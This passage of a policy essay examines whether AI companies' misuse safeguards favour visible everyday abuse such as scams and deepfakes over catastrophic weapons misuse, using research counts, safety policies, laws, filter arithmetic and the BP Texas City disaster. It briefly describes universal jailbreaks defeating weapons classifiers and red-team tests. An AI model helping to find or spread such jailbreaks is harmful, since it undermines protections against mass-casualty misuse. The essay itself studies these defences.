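| Accuracy (invented facts, coding errors) | 24 | 1.6% | 28 | 0.8% |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 8 | 0.5% | 53 | 1.5% |
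| Medicine | 9 | 0.6% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Flattery, persuasion and similar behaviour | 6 | 0.4% | 16 | 0.4% |

Relative to their output, companies wrote about twice as much as universities on errors, which annoy paying customers, and about a third as much on misinformation, spam and phishing, which mostly hurt other people. Trout's distinction between harm to customers and harm to strangers would predict this. The numbers are small, but gaps of this size would be unlikely if the two groups had the same interests. The gaps are also consistent with the weak scam safeguards that Reuters found in its phishing test.

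The study supports the complaint that companies neglect everyday harm, but only part of that harm is misuse. When a chatbot invents a medical fact or flatters a lonely user, nobody is misusing it. Only the search for misinformation, spam and phishing was mainly about people using AI to hurt others, and its keywords did not include deepfakes, harassment or hate speech. A company paper on training a model not to produce slurs would probably count as alignment, the category that grew. The sample was also mostly work on text models, so it would have missed much of the research on fake images.

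Strauss and colleagues did not search separately for papers on catastrophic misuse. An AI model sorted the papers by topic, and it could have put a study of bioweapon jailbreaks under testing, or under privacy and security. So they can't compare research on scams with research on pathogens, and neither can Delaney and colleagues.

Strauss and colleagues blame commercial motives for companies' neglect of deployed products in their research. They also blame the influence of people worried about existential risk, who they think have drawn attention away from present harm and toward unlikely disasters. This is nearly the reverse of the claim that incentives steer safeguards toward visible everyday abuse. Their evidence for this explanation is thin, because universities neglected deployed products too. When they used two AI models to classify the papers on testing, only about 15–35% dealt substantially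 with products in use, and the share was similar for companies and universities. Researchers outside the companies rarely have data on how customers use a product, which is the main reason Strauss and colleagues want companies to share it.

Secrecy could also explain some of the trends. The companies and several of the universities published less generative AI research in 2024 than in 2023, and Google DeepMind's output fell especially steeply. Strauss and colleagues cite reporting that the lab was holding papers back for competitive reasons. A company can also run a safeguard for years without writing a paper about it. Every large developer uses content filtering, but only four papers in Strauss and colleagues' database were about it, and at least two of those were about screening advertisements at Google.

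*Brainrot* (2026) argues that companies neglect a different and harder problem, the effect of chatbots on people's thinking and mental health, and prefer problems where early progress builds trust in the product. It also suggests that university research has followed, because the industry has the money and the computers and hires away the talent. The paper acknowledges that this explanation rests heavily on its authors' own perception, but the hypothesis is worth taking seriously. If it is right, companies choose safety problems partly for how easy they are to solve, which could favour filters for nerve gas recipes as well as filters for slurs.

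### What AI researchers say about safety research

Trout thinks a survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024), shows that catastrophic risks are the more neglected ones. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues wrote to people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 responded, 15% of those with a working email address. They asked roughly half of the respondents how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with how much it does now. Of the 1,329 who answered, 70% chose "more" or "much more".

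The respondents read one of two versions of the question. One gave four examples of safety research, including work on long-term existential risks. The other added a fifth, methods for finding and reducing bias in AI models. Trout points out that fewer people chose "much more" when they saw the bias example, and infers that researchers consider catastrophic risks especially neglected.

Grace and colleagues had compared answers to the two versions and found almost no difference. The averages differed by 0.03 standard deviations (*p* = 0.564), so a gap at least this large would appear more than half the time even if the wording had no effect. They therefore combined the two groups. Their test compared averages, so it doesn't quite rule out a change in "much more" answers alone, but Trout offers no test of that change.

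Even a real difference would be weak evidence about the visibility claim. Biased decisions are a failure of the product rather than abuse by someone using it. The second version still included existential risk among its examples, so respondents never had to choose between the two. The question was also about society, which includes universities and governments as well as companies. Few respondents could have known what any company spent on safeguards, and a researcher who wanted more public grants for safety would have given the same answer as one who thought OpenAI was careless.

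Researchers' wish for more safety research also seems to change little with what companies do. In an earlier survey, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), 68% of researchers wanted to give AI safety a higher priority, compared with 47% in a 2016 survey that defined safety differently. Companies then published dozens of safety papers before the 2023 survey, in which the share was two points higher than in 2021. Grace and colleagues also found that 54% of researchers considered alignment a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but that they did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems.

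### OpenAI's computing pledge

Staff and computing power are closer to what a company spends. The best-known promise about either came in 2023, when OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to find ways of controlling AI systems more capable than people and pledged it 20% of the company's computing power. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Goldman (2024). Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". By late August at least eight more researchers had left, including the cofounder John Schulman (Fortune, August 2024).

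About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (May 2024) that it never received the promised computing power. They said OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips, even though its total use never came close to 20%. According to Quartz, one source said OpenAI had not made clear whether it had promised 20% or 5% a year for four years. The New Yorker later put the team's actual share at about 1–2%, on the company's oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew. If that is right, OpenAI did not provide even 5% a year.

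These accounts rely heavily on unnamed sources, some of whom may have left on bad terms. But they are consistent with each other and with what Leike said publicly. Trout treats the disbanding as evidence that the industry neglects catastrophic risks.

The episode is weaker evidence about misuse. The superalignment team worked on AI systems that escape human control, not on people who use AI as a weapon. Leike blamed the company's emphasis on products, and nothing in these reports suggests that the team's chips went to filters for slurs or nude images instead. OpenAI later built serious safeguards against hacking, so the company can evidently neglect one kind of catastrophic risk while working on another. Some of the research also continued at Anthropic, where Leike went on to do similar work.

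Figures for 2025 and 2026 are sparse. The gap between xAI's two or three safety staff and the dozens at its competitors is notable, but headcounts don't show how any of those teams divided its time between scams, sexual images and weapons.

The two studies of company research and the news reports about staffing do not give spending on safeguards by type of misuse. Without those figures, nobody outside the companies can check directly whether visible abuse gets more than its share. Even if companies released the figures, they would need careful reading. An investigator who tracks suspicious accounts may look for fraudsters and people planning poisonings in the same week, so the investigator's salary is hard to assign to one type of misuse. Costs can also fall without any loss of protection, as they did with Anthropic's weapons classifiers, and in a budget that would look like declining interest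 in catastrophic misuse.

### The misuse that companies report

Several developers publish reports on abusers they have caught. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that called for a pause on giant AI experiments in 2023, lists such reports through late 2025 in a comparison of AI companies. The table combines that list with Strauss and colleagues' account of Anthropic's March 2025 report.

| Company | Reports on misuse of its AI | Kinds of misuse described |
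|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Seven, from February 2024 to October 2025 | State-linked hacking, covert influence campaigns, phishing, malware, election interference |
| Anthropic | Two, in March and August 2025 | In March: recruitment fraud, malware, harvesting of login details, political bot networks |
| Google | One, in January 2025 | Deception, persuasion and hacking, by groups ranging from scammers to state-aligned actors |
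| Meta | None on its AI models, though it reports regularly on its social networks | – |
| xAI | None | – |

Most of these cases fall between highly visible abuse and catastrophic misuse. Fraud and phishing are everyday abuse, but they rarely embarrass a particular developer. State-linked hacking is more serious, though usually far short of catastrophe. Sexual deepfakes and biological weapons, the standard examples of visible and catastrophic misuse, don't appear in these summaries.

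The absence of a kind of misuse from these reports doesn't mean that companies ignore it. Anthropic, for example, publishes separate figures on banned accounts and on the child abuse material it reports to the US clearing house for such cases. A company that caught someone asking about pathogens might tell the police but not the public, to avoid showing others what it can detect. Companies also choose which cases to describe, and a foreign spying case is more newsworthy than another romance scam. The reports are therefore a poor guide to how common each kind of misuse is, and a worse one to how much a company spends on stopping it.

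OpenAI, Anthropic and Google employ people to look for abuse that has not yet become a scandal. Strauss and colleagues object that Anthropic documented fraud and bot networks in early 2025 while its new research initiatives concerned the inner workings and values of its models. That is a fair point about research, but fraud investigators have little reason to write papers, which criminals would also read.

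Companies' arrangements for warning each other lean more clearly toward catastrophe. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum to share information about weaknesses in their safeguards, attempts to manipulate their models, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. According to the Future of Life Institute, the agreement is limited to risks to national security and public safety, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced hacking. It gives OpenAI a reason to warn Anthropic after banning someone who was trying to make a pathogen, but probably not after banning a ring of ordinary fraudsters. Companies that cared mainly about visible abuse would be unlikely to have limited it this way, although the institute adds that it is unclear how they have carried out the agreement or used it.

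## Whether frontier safety commitments and laws correct the bias

Most of the leading AI developers have published a frontier safety policy, a set of rules for testing their most capable models for severe risks and adding safeguards when a model becomes dangerous enough. These policies mostly don't cover fraud and sexual deepfakes, and neither does the agreement under which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI share warnings. A company that follows such a policy has to prepare for attacks that have never made the news, so the policies could offset any incentive to focus on visible abuse, depending on what companies do when following them becomes expensive.

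### From a threat to a safeguard

A company starts by naming a severe harm, such as an attack with a biological weapon, and working out how a model could help someone cause it. It then sets a capability threshold. Anthropic's 2025 policy put one at the point where a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The company tests new models for the relevant skills. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must add safeguards against misuse and protect the model's parameters from theft, since a thief could run the model without any filters. Most policies require the company to hold the model back if it can't reduce the risk enough.

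A careless test can make the threshold meaningless. A model trained to refuse questions about viruses may do badly on a virology exam even though it knows the answers, so testers have to draw out everything it can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve policies, only seven of which commit to this. A company without this commitment could easily underestimate its model.

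OpenAI rates a model High if it significantly increases an existing danger, for instance by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. These models need strong safeguards before release. OpenAI rates a model Critical if it creates a new kind of danger, for instance by helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new pathogen. These models need safeguards during development.

Thresholds like these let a company act without first settling how likely an attack is, and without the smaller incident that the inoculation argument assumes it needs as a warning. The table counts how many of the twelve policies cover each danger, based on METR's short summaries.

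| Danger | Policies that cover it |
|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | 11 |
| Cyber attack | 10, or 11 with Cohere's rules on malware |
| AI that speeds up AI research | 6 |
| Large-scale manipulation | 2 |
| Illegal discrimination | 2 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 1 |
| Scams, or sexual deepfakes of adults | 0 |

Companies usually deal with scams and deepfakes in their terms of use, so the zero doesn't mean they ignore them. But the terms of use don't oblige a company to test how good a new model is at fraud, or to delay the release if it is good at it.

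### The promise made in Seoul

Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish their own, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Each would define the risks it considered intolerable and would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep the risk below its thresholds. The policies were due before the next summit, in Paris in early 2025.

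Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, well after the deadline, only twelve of the twenty had kept the easiest part of the promise, which was to publish a policy. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published nothing, including the French developer Mistral and China's Zhipu AI. Of the other two, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

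The harder commitment was to stop developing or releasing a model if necessary. METR found that nine of the twelve policies contain conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development. Each company writes its own conditions, so they can differ a lot in strength.

Cohere, which sells AI mainly to businesses, shows that a signatory could put everyday problems first. Its policy concerns malware, child sexual exploitation, insecure code and illegal discrimination. When Cohere signed the commitments in Seoul, its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, welcomed the industry's growing attention to misinformation, data security and bias, and argued for putting the most likely problems first. These priorities resemble those the visibility claim describes, but Gomez justified them by how often the harm happens, not by the risk of embarrassment.

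### Three decisions that followed a threshold

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a stricter set of protections called ASL-3. The company could no longer rule out that the model could significantly help someone build a CBRN weapon, though it had not established that it could. Its policy required the stricter protections unless it had shown that a model was safely below the threshold. It had considered the same question for its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and decided that the ordinary protections were enough. The threshold therefore affected at least when the company applied the stricter protections.

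Under the ordinary protections, Anthropic trained its models to refuse dangerous requests about weapons. ASL-3 added weapons classifiers, a second round of checks afterwards, and rewards for outsiders who find jailbreaks. Anthropic also adopted more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave its secure computers. A model's parameters make a very large file, so the limit would slow a thief's copying and give the company time to notice. If, for example, the file were one terabyte and the limit were 10 megabytes a second, copying it would take more than a day.

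Anthropic deliberately kept the new misuse protections narrow. It designed them to stop universal jailbreaks that would help somebody through the whole process of making a CBRN weapon, not other kinds of misuse. They aren't meant to withhold single facts that are easy to find elsewhere, such as the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin. Protections this narrow could produce the gap that the British red team found between biology and other subjects, although the team didn't name the model it tested. They show how a policy can direct effort toward preventing catastrophe without improving defences against scams.

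OpenAI made a similar decision two months later, when it launched ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that can browse the web and run code. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but gave it a High rating as a precaution. This was the company's first High rating for biology, according to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*. It then gave the same rating to GPT-5's reasoning model.

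Outside opinion was divided. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting before it had proof and for letting outsiders attack the safeguards. The blog post *ChatGPT Agent* made the narrower complaint that OpenAI's standard for protecting a model from theft is too vague for any outsider to show that the company had failed to meet it. Both points can be right, because outsiders can attack a filter through the ordinary product but can't inspect a company's internal security.

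These two decisions are good evidence that a threshold can direct effort toward a danger even without a scandal. The third decision is harder to interpret. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical hacking rating for its unreleased model Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer running it.

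OpenAI restricted Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them later to people who defend computer systems. It also made the model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts that looked risky, and warned that the safeguards would at first interfere with some legitimate work. Two days later, it released the rest of the model widely (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

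The release came only 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI's policy permits this because it allows the release of a Critical model once the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but OpenAI decides when they do. The attack on Hugging Face in July also makes it hard to credit the threshold alone for OpenAI's caution, because the company already had public reasons to be careful about hacking. However, it had treated its models as High in hacking since February, five months before that attack.

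### The retreat from pausing

Pledges to pause development have held up less well than pledges to add safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic removed from its policy the promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

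There is a serious argument for such a condition, since a careful developer that stops alone may let less careful ones take the lead. But the condition also releases Anthropic from its promise when the race is closest, which is when, according to economic theory, it has the strongest reason to cut corners. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since 2023, five of them from version 3.0 onward. Frequent revision is reasonable in a field that changes this fast, but it means Anthropic can drop a promise in the next version.

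The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing the whole industry, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. This support depends on companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping together on terms that everyone can verify, and no company has promised to pause first.

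Seven outside experts graded nine companies for the index on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and other evidence up to 3 June 2026. The Institute also surveyed the companies, and five responded. Anthropic received the highest grade, which was only a C+.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the Institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of the graders share its worries. Mistral, which came last, objected that the method penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can build in their own controls. These are good reasons to treat the grades as informed opinion, but they matter less for the finding about pause pledges, since anyone can check it by comparing the old policies with the new ones.

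Two of the six areas are useful for assessing the visibility claim. "Risk assessment" covers how well a company tests for dangerous abilities. "Current harms" covers safety benchmarks, privacy, labelling of AI-made content, incident handling and military use.

| Company | Published frontier safety policy | Current harms | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C | C+ |
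| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | C+ |
| Meta | Yes | D- | D+ |
| xAI | Yes | F | D- |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | No | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | C- | F |
| DeepSeek | No | D- | F |
| Mistral | No | F | F |

Four of the five companies with a policy did better on testing for dangers than on current harms. Of the four companies without a policy, three did worse on testing and the fourth, Mistral, failed both. This is roughly what one would expect if the policies shifted effort toward catastrophic risk. But nine companies are a small sample, and companies that worry about catastrophe may be more likely both to write a policy and to test their models. "Current harms" also covers much more than everyday abuse, so a company with a low grade there may still protect well against scams or deepfakes.

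### Four versions of xAI's policy

xAI has changed its policy more visibly than most. In February 2025 xAI published a draft that applied only to future models "not currently in development". Its thresholds were placeholders, written as "X%" with an example beside each. Several of the examples were below what existing models could do. For a test of practical virology, the draft suggested a limit of 15%, while the best models of the time scored 35.4%. A competitive model could have met such a limit only if it refused to answer or had never learned the material.

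xAI promised a new version within three months but took about six. The version that xAI published on 20 August 2025 dropped the limits on what a model could know and set two limits on how it behaved. Grok had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and had to lie less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's normal answers with its answers under pressure. The second limit is remarkably generous, since a model that lied 49% of the time would pass.

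Even so, The Information reported that xAI violated its own policy with Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model released shortly after the policy appeared. The watchdog AI Lab Watch had noticed the violation by reading xAI's documents.

In a version of its policy dated 30 December 2025, xAI kept both limits and adopted California's legal definition of a catastrophic risk. It also described how it monitored Grok's public posts on X, "observing and rapidly responding" to the kinds of risk the policy covered. The scandal over Grok's sexual images broke within days. The policy didn't cover such images, so xAI's slow response was not a breach, but it shows how little a policy about mass casualties does for victims of everyday abuse.

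The June 2026 version follows the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. xAI now names four dangers: CBRN weapons, hacking, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation. It treats hacking much more seriously than in 2025, when it relied on Grok's ordinary refusals because outside tests had found the model less able than a human professional. It also promises to release a model only if the risk is "acceptable".

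xAI's policy now covers more dangers than before but gives outsiders less to check. It drops both numerical limits, the named tests, and the detailed list of weapon-making steps that Grok must not help with. AI Lab Watch could catch xAI in 2025 because the company had published a number, but it would now have to dispute xAI's judgement of what is acceptable.

### What the law punishes

California's SB 53 has made it riskier for a company to ignore its own policy. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 29 September 2025, and it has applied since January 2026. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) lists the main duties. A developer must publish a safety framework, publish a report before it offers a new frontier model to others, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's emergency office, and report critical safety incidents. Large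 developers must also comply with the framework they publish.

SB 53 turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, but the company still writes the promise. A developer that sets precise limits can break the law by missing one, a risk that vague limits greatly reduce. The law may therefore discourage companies from publishing numbers, although there is no evidence that xAI removed its numbers for this reason. According to the law firm Steptoe, lawmakers had earlier considered independent audits and a compulsory "kill switch" but left both out. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) endorses the law partly because it lets developers choose their own safety measures.

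SB 53 covers only catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. A million small frauds would not count, whatever their combined cost. The definition covers a model that gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, but it covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. An AI-assisted attack on a power grid might therefore fall outside it if a criminal directs each step.

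Laws against visible abuse often carry much larger fines than frontier safety laws. The table gives the maximum fine under each law and what it would come to for a company with yearly revenue of $80 billion.

| Law | What it concerns | Largest fine | For a company with $80bn revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Online Safety Act | Illegal and harmful content on online services | £18m or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | $8bn |
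| EU ban on AI-made intimate images, from 2 December 2026 | Systems that make such images without consent | €35m or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $5.6bn |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Includes severe risks from the most capable models | €15m or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $2.4bn |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | $1m per violation | $1m per violation |
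| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Severe harm from frontier models | $1m, then $3m for later violations | $1m, then $3m |

A company of this size takes in $1 million of revenue in about seven minutes. If managers looked only at fines, they would worry far more about sexual images in Britain than about a missed weapons test in California, so in this respect the law reinforces the bias. The EU comes closest to treating the two alike, but even there the maximum fine for intimate images is more than twice the maximum for neglecting severe risks.

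Comparing maximum fines exaggerates the difference, because regulators rarely impose them, and Ofcom had not reached a decision on X nine months after opening its case. Many laws against visible abuse also apply to people other than the model's developer. The American Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The law puts pressure on a company like xAI, whose chatbot posts on X, but much less on a developer that sells only a chatbot.

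Governments can also do far more than fine a company. The Future of Life Institute reports that the US Commerce Department ordered Claude Fable 5 suspended on national security grounds within days of its release by Anthropic in June 2026. The order used export-control powers and did not depend on SB 53. Losing its newest model even briefly could easily cost a company of Anthropic's size more than any fine California might impose. The episode supports the view that fear of government intervention gives companies a reason to guard against catastrophe. But the model already had safeguards, and they did not prevent the order.

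### Cheap promises and expensive ones

The commitments arguably correct the bias. They direct companies to guard against weapons and hacking, and Anthropic and OpenAI acted on their biological thresholds without waiting for an attack.

The commitments can also be read as a form of advertising. A company gets credit when it publishes a policy, and few customers will read the next version. The weakened pause pledges and xAI's early breach fit this reading. The policies may also have had less effect than they seem to have had. Anthropic's founders were worried about catastrophe before they wrote a policy, and might have built the same classifiers without one.

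How much a promise hurts a company's business explains the record better than either reading does alone. Companies have mostly kept promises to use safeguards like weapons classifiers, which are now cheap to run and turn away few customers. Pausing can make a company fall behind its competitors, and four leading developers weakened their promise to pause before anyone had forced them to keep it. Trout's account of competition would also predict this pattern. OpenAI's training pauses in the summer of 2026 are the main evidence against this explanation, but they followed the attack on Hugging Face.

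A policy can work even if a company adopted it for its image. Once the company publishes a threshold, journalists and rivals can hold it to that threshold, so its reputation can suffer if it neglects a danger that has never materialised. This works only while outsiders can tell whether the company has kept its commitment, and it gives companies that expect to fall short a reason to publish less.

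## Whether defences against everyday abuse carry over to catastrophic misuse

Even if incentives do steer safeguards toward visible abuse, the inoculation argument could still hold if safeguards against embarrassing abuse also stopped people planning more serious harm. A nudity filter doesn't stop them, but some other safeguards probably do, since a ban works the same way on a fraudster and a would-be poisoner.

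### Shared tools and specific knowledge

Most safeguards have some parts that work against any misuse and others that the company has to build for each danger. The division below is a rough judgement.

| Safeguard | Usable against any misuse | Needed for each danger |
|---|---|---|
| Account monitoring and bans | Software that links accounts and suspends them | Signs that a conversation is dangerous |
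| Identity checks | Nearly everything | Proof that, say, a biologist has a legitimate reason to ask |
| Investigators | Skill in tracing people and keeping evidence | Knowledge of what a suspicious laboratory question looks like |
| Reporting channels | Contacts with police and other companies | Rules on what to share and with whom |
| Classifiers | Training method, software, known jailbreaks | Definitions of forbidden content, examples, a blocking threshold |
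| Rewards for jailbreaks | Payments and a way to submit findings | Test questions, and experts to grade the answers |

Tools that can be used against both everyday abuse and catastrophic misuse often don't work against the latter without other tools built specifically for it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that suspends an account after repeated suspicious requests, then warns the user, then bans the account. Staff review the worst cases and report them to the authorities. A fraud team could have built this process, but it starts only when something marks a request as suspicious, and a classifier trained on phishing emails won't flag a question about growing bacteria.

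Fraud also leaves traces that a lone attacker may not. A fraud ring might send thousands of similar messages from dozens of linked accounts, while somebody planning a biological attack could ask a few hundred varied questions from one paid account. Software that looks for repeated messages and linked accounts could easily miss that person.

Finished classifiers seem to carry over worst. The model that resisted the British red team for hours on biology complied with other requests within minutes. In that case a defence against catastrophic misuse failed to carry over to other misuse, but there is no obvious reason why a scam filter would work better against requests about pathogens.

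Methods carry over more easily. Unlearning, for example, was first used to remove personal data and later to remove dangerous knowledge. Identity checks come from banks, which use them against money laundering. OpenAI guards against severe hacking on Astra by treating risky-looking accounts more strictly, a technique familiar from fraud prevention.

A jailbreak found in one category of misuse can also be useful in another, both to attackers and to developers. Someone working on a weapon could try the trick that hackers used on Claude in 2025, and a company can train its weapons classifiers on jailbreaks from people seeking erotica. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper adds newly found jailbreaks to its training data and updates its models every 24 hours.

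These cases show that companies can reuse techniques, but none shows that a reused technique has prevented a mass-casualty attack. Such prevention would be hard to document even if it had happened.

### The same filter against scams and mass murder

A safeguard can be good enough for one harm and not for another. Suppose a filter stops 99% of malicious requests, and each attempt has the same independent chance of getting through. The company may also ban an account after its third blocked attempt.

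| Threat | Filter alone | Filter and ban |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 fraudsters who each try 100 scams | 10,000 scams get through | About 300 scams get through |
| 20 attackers who each try once to cause mass harm | 18% chance that at least one gets through | 18% |
| One such attacker who tries up to 50 times | 39% chance of getting through | 3% |

If a company's filter stops 99% of attempts, it cuts a million scams to 10,000, which is a large success. If 20 attackers attempt catastrophic misuse against the same filter, even one success is a disaster, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. To reduce that chance to 1%, the company would need a filter that stops 99.95% of attempts, letting through one-twentieth as many.

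The ban does nothing about people who try only once. It helps a lot against the persistent attacker, whose chance of success falls from about 39% with 50 tries to about 3% with three. It also removes most of the remaining scams, because fraudsters lose their accounts long before their hundredth attempt. But if the attacker can open ten accounts, he gets at least 30 tries and his chance rises to 26%. The ban therefore works much better if the company also checks identities.

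Account bans also depend on a good filter. If the filter stops only half of dangerous requests, an attacker who loses his account after three blocked attempts has an 88% chance of getting at least one request through before the ban. A company with an excellent ban system but no effective weapons classifier would be in roughly this position.

Real attempts aren't independent, and for catastrophic misuse this matters more than the exact percentages. If a novice needs ten answers to grow a virus, the chance that ten of his 50 requests get past the safeguards by luck is less than one in a billion. He is much more likely to succeed with a universal jailbreak. If he gets one from somebody else, he may never have a request blocked, so the company may never ban him.

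A scam filter's success rate doesn't show whether its failures are spread across many users or concentrated in a few. If the filter lets through 1% of a million requests, every fraudster may occasionally get lucky, or 1% of them may have a jailbreak that always works. The company sees 10,000 scams either way. For weapons, the second situation is far more dangerous, and a low overall rate of scams doesn't rule it out.

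### What BP measured at Texas City

In oil refining, one company did well at preventing frequent small harms but badly at preventing a rare large one. Engineers in the industry distinguish personal safety, which means preventing accidents such as falls and car crashes that usually hurt one worker, from process safety, which means preventing leaks, fires and explosions.

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City restarted a unit after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without draining any, while faulty instruments failed to warn them that it was too full. The liquid overflowed, shot out of a vent that had no flare to burn it off, and exploded. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), 15 people died and 180 were injured. Everyone who died was in or near office trailers that BP had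 placed close to the vent.

BP's refineries had to report deaths, injuries and days off work to their superiors, but did not have to report any explicit measures of process safety. In 2003–2004, safety counted for 10% of the Texas City bonus scheme, compared with 50% for cost. The scheme's only safety measure was the rate of recordable injuries, which excludes deaths. In July 2004 the site reported its best injury rate ever. Three people died there that year, and BP still raised the site's bonuses.

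Measures of process safety were getting worse at the same time. From 2002 to 2004, leaks and other escapes of material rose from 399 to 607, and the share of process safety tasks that staff completed fell from 95% to 79%. The manager responsible noted that the completion rate had been falling since BP took it out of the bonus formula in 2003.

BP's executives decided against intervening at the Texas City refinery because injury rates had improved. Consultants who surveyed the refinery shortly before the explosion reported that workers thought their managers were "too worried about seat belts" and not worried enough about a catastrophe. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found the same bias at OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, which concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates. OSHA made only one planned process safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998, according to Oil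 & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*.

A second inquiry, by the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), reached a similar conclusion. BP set up the panel, usually called the Baker Panel, on the Safety Board's advice. The panel reviewed safety management at all five of BP's American refineries and left the causes of the explosion to the Board. It found that BP had significantly improved personal safety and had mistaken this for evidence that process safety was acceptable too, which gave the company "a false sense of confidence". Other companies also used injury rates as evidence of process safety.

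An AI company could make the same mistake. A drop in scams and offensive answers would be a real improvement, but it would not show how long the company's weapons safeguards would last against an expert. Managers who get a bonus for reducing complaints would have little reason to test this.

Texas City is also evidence against the idea that small incidents teach defenders, because BP had many relevant ones. A 2002 study had warned of a possible major accident after more than 80 releases of oil or gas in two years. In the five years before the explosion, the liquid in the tower rose above the range of its gauge in more than three-quarters of startups, and operators didn't report it. After serious accidents at BP's plant in Grangemouth, Scotland, in 2000, British regulators concluded that preventing major accidents required a specific focus on process safety. BP's leaders passed this lesson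 on to their refineries but didn't make sure anyone acted on it.

For AI companies, the closest equivalents of those leaks are jailbreaks that draw out weapons advice and blocked users who kept asking about pathogens. These are much better warnings of catastrophic misuse than a rise in romance scams, but they help only if somebody records them and has the authority to respond.

The two reports don't show that BP underfunded process safety to pay for personal safety. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board blamed years of budget cuts under BP and the refinery's previous owner, Amoco. The Baker Panel couldn't establish whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety projects to save costs. The evidence is therefore stronger that good results on small harms hid the risk of a large one than that spending on small harms led BP to neglect large ones. It also comes mainly from one company, which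 investigators examined because its refinery had exploded. Other refineries with falling injury rates may have been safe.

### Where refineries differ from AI misuse

A good record on catastrophic misuse is even less reassuring than a refinery's years without an explosion. Unlike corrosion in a refinery, attackers deliberately search for weak points, and one who finds a jailbreak can sell it to others. A new jailbreak can defeat in one afternoon a safeguard that had worked for months.

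Other differences make defences more likely to carry over in AI. Personal and process safety in a refinery share managers and budgets but little equipment. A handrail, for example, prevents falls but doesn't stop a tower from being overfilled. An AI company can use the same accounts, logs and investigators for all its customers' requests, and the software that bans a fraudster can also ban a poisoner.

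The leading AI developers also measure some of the right things. They let outside experts attack their biological safeguards and record the hours spent, and their frontier safety policies require tests for dangerous abilities. At BP's Texas City refinery, a process safety group kept its own figures, but these didn't affect bonuses or the refinery's main targets. The comparison with BP is therefore most worrying for developers without such a policy, or whose policy sets no limits that outsiders can check.

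### Whether scandals pay for useful tools

The best argument for carry-over is that everyday abuse gives a company reason to buy safeguards that it wouldn't buy to prevent catastrophe alone. In the earlier example, a company worth $100 billion turned down a $60 million safeguard against catastrophe because it would save only $50 million a year. Suppose $40 million of the $60 million is for account monitoring and investigators, which the company already has because of fraud. The safeguard would then cost only $20 million more, so the company would buy it even if it were no more worried about catastrophe.

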